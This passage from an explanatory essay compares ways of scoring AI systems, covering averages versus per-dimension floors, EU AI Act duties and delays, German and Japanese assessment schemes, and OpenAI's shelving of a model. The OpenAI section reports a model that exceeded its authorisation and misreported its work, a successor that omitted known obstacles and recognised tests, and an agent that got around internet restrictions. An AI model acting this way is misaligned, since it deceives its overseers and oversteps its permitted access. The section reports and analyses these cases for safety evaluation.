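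The mean and the maximum are both easy to distort. C's mean with n scenarios is 1 + 19/n, which is lower than D's only if the list has at least seven scenarios. A team could get from six to seven by adding a scenario with very little risk. It could also lower the maximum by splitting the most dangerous scenario. If a risk is probability times impact, dividing C's worst scenario into ten variants, each a tenth as likely, turns one risk of 20 into ten risks of 2. C's maximum is then lower than D's, but its total is still 29. An assessor should therefore also ask for the total and the list of scenarios.

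### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and has no total score. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

- Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be acceptable.
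- Article 13 covers transparency. The people who deploy the system must be able to interpret its output and use it properly.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions must state the level of accuracy.

The Act's approach is closest to setting a floor for every dimension, because a provider can't make up for poor oversight with excellent accuracy. But it uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" without specifying how high the floors are. The provider has to decide that and justify it, so the Act also relies on a written argument. Article 9 also allows some trade-offs, since the provider has to consider how measures for different duties affect one another and find an appropriate balance.

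Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

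One reason for the delay was that the supporting European standards were late. A provider who follows a standard formally recognised by the European Commission is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, before the drafts on risk management and on accuracy and robustness. At that time, the two bodies hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. CEN's planned date for the European version of the AI quality model is July 2027, less than five months before the first of the new deadlines.

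### Mapping the Act to measurable qualities

Until the standards are ready, providers have to work out what to measure. *Navigating the EU AI Act*, by researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for safe software, maps Articles 9 to 15 to the attributes in their extended quality model. These are the entries for the four articles above.

| Article | Quality attributes in the mapping |
|---|---|
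| 9, risk management | Risk identification, testability, value alignment |
| 13, transparency | User transparency, interpretability, documentability, self-descriptiveness, user engagement, and whether users can recognise that the system suits their needs |
| 14, human oversight | Ten attributes, including intervenability, explainability, monitorability and fairness |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Nine attributes, including functional correctness, robustness, fault tolerance and resistance to attack |

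An engineer can't measure "appropriate accuracy", but she can use the table to set a requirement for functional correctness and test it. The table also shows why averaging results by article would be a bad idea. Interpretability and documentability appear under both Article 13 and Article 14, so the quality of a single manual could affect both scores.

The entry for Article 9 seems incomplete. Of the five parts of safety in the ISO/IEC model, only risk identification appears anywhere in the mapping, although a provider would need most of the others to make the remaining risk acceptable. The published table is a summary, so the researchers' detailed version may include more. Either way, they recommend industry standards such as ISO 26262 for safety. They based the mapping on their experience and the provisional text of December 2023, and another team could justify a different one.

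Scores alone aren't enough when several companies build one product, so the researchers propose contracts in which each company states what it assumes about its suppliers' work and what it guarantees in return. Their example is the explainability of a component that recognises traffic signs. The company that supplies the recognition function assumes, among other things, that someone can analyse the component to understand its behaviour. Its guarantee to the car manufacturer holds only if all its assumptions do.

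This works like a set of minimum requirements, all of which must be met. If one supplier fails to provide the explanations, excellent work by the others doesn't restore the guarantee. But the manufacturer at least learns which assumption failed, which she couldn't tell from a lower average.

Cars are a slightly awkward example because the final Act leaves them mostly to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. The duties in Articles 9 to 15 don't apply to cars directly, though the Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The method would apply more directly to, for example, recruitment software built on another company's model.

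### Assessment schemes that keep the dimensions apart

Three schemes from Japan and Germany also assess dimensions separately, and all three let the required strictness depend on the use.

The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, first published in 2020 by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), separates qualities that matter to users from internal ones. The first group includes performance, fairness and risk avoidance. The second includes how well the data cover the intended conditions and how stable the trained model is. Developers set a level for each user-facing quality, and these levels determine how thoroughly they must check the internal qualities. For performance, they also decide whether a target is mandatory or only something to aim for. A car's braking system could therefore have a strict safety level and a relaxed performance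 level, but its training data would still have to satisfy the strict one.

The 2021 *AI Assessment Catalog* from Fraunhofer IAIS, another German research institute, has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. Reliability includes both correctness and robustness. The assessor first decides how much protection each dimension needs, based on the damage a failure could do, and can leave out those where a failure would do little damage. She then examines the risks in each remaining dimension and writes a conclusion. She looks for conflicts between dimensions only at the end, which is when she would have to discuss the side effects of a monitor like SMIRK's.

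MISSION KI, a German government-funded initiative, published a voluntary quality standard in 2025 for AI systems below the Act's high-risk class. The standard's six headings are data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. Safety isn't one of them, which is understandable for products unlikely to injure anyone, but a buyer who plans to use such a product somewhere more dangerous would need a separate safety result.

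Separate conclusions take longer to read than a single grade, and a busy buyer may combine them into one anyway. The schemes can't prevent this, but they do let the buyer see each result. A buyer given only a single grade of 0.838 can't tell that it includes a safety score of 0.60.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was more capable in some ways than the one it was already selling. It had planned to release Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

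Most of the known reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra come from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't accurately disclose its actions in some tests. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the report did not identify them.

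Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. This gain in persistence may be connected to the loss in honesty, since a model that keeps working through obstacles may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Averaging the results could have made the gain compensate for the loss, but OpenAI evidently didn't let one offset the other.

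"Safety" here covers more than it does in the ISO/IEC definition. Exceeding an authorisation can endanger property, but misreporting completed work is closer to a failure of transparency, so the model may have fallen below two separate floors. None of these accounts includes a score, a threshold or a result from an outside tester. Jain's "bar" sounds like a floor, but Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI set the limit before the tests or decided afterwards that the model wasn't good enough.

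OpenAI also gave up relatively little, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market and the company lost only an upgrade. It was under pressure too, because three days earlier it had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions. Mint reports that OpenAI said this was a different model. There is no evidence that the publicity determined the decision, but it would have made a release harder to defend.

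OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. The successor's results make it harder to tell which rule OpenAI applied. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This omission resembles one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which presumably covers the same behaviour.

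OpenAI's rule therefore can't be that a new model must match the old one on every safety test. The omissions in GPT-6.2 may have been milder than those in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have thought that better monitoring made up for them. Either would be a reasonable ground for release. But without the scores for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI lowered the standard. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as the challenge grows. That is plausible, particularly since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

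### Are floors arbitrary?

One objection to floors is that nobody can justify setting the limit at 0.80 rather than 0.79. Two practically identical cars can get different results because one scores 0.79 on a single dimension and the other scores 0.80. A car that scores 0.99 on three dimensions and 0.79 on transparency fails, while one that scores 0.80 on all four passes. Standards bodies don't specify what the limits should be.

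Part of the reply is that every rule contains a number somebody chose. In the example, the choice between A and B depended on whether safety was weighted at 25% or 30%, and few people could defend either figure. A floor is easier to debate, because most people can form an opinion on whether a car may fail four hazards out of 20, while hardly anyone can say how much transparency is worth in units of safety.

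Assessors can also derive a floor from the harm they are trying to prevent. Suppose the public will accept at most one dangerous failure per million hours of driving, and a dangerous situation arises once every 1,000 hours. A car then meets 1,000 dangerous situations in a million hours and may fail in only one, so the floor for safety is 0.999. With its score of 0.85, B would fail in 150. If the tested hazards were representative of those on the road, the manufacturer should release neither car, although B passed the floor of 0.80.

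Using 0.80 as the floor for all four dimensions was more arbitrary than the objection suggests, because the scores measure different things and a level that is tolerable for one may be far too low for another. A floor for transparency might be based on a test with drivers, for example by requiring that 95% of them know the braking function doesn't work at night.

Where nobody has agreed on a tolerable failure rate, an assessor can start from the performance of what the system would replace. ISO/IEC's guidance on evaluating AI quality suggests using the existing approach as a benchmark for correctness, and this also works for safety. The clinic considering a chat assistant for parents' messages could require it to miss no more emergencies than its nurses do now. The clinic could justify that limit, but if the nurses already miss too many emergencies, the assistant would be allowed to miss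 as many.

Deriving the floor still requires somebody to judge that one failure per million hours is acceptable. The exact figure will also be a little arbitrary, as with speed limits. A driver at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a town is still better off setting a limit than telling drivers to balance speed against safety.

The more serious danger is that a developer changes the floor after seeing the results. Outsiders could notice that SMIRK had two different limits for repeated misses only because both were public. A developer who publishes the floor and the reasons for it before testing can still change it, but then has to explain the change to people who know the test results.

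The derivation usually fails at the first step for a general-purpose model with no fixed operational domain. Its developer can still publish a limit for a defined set of tasks. For example, before testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have stated the rate of unintended outcomes in office tasks that would stop the release.
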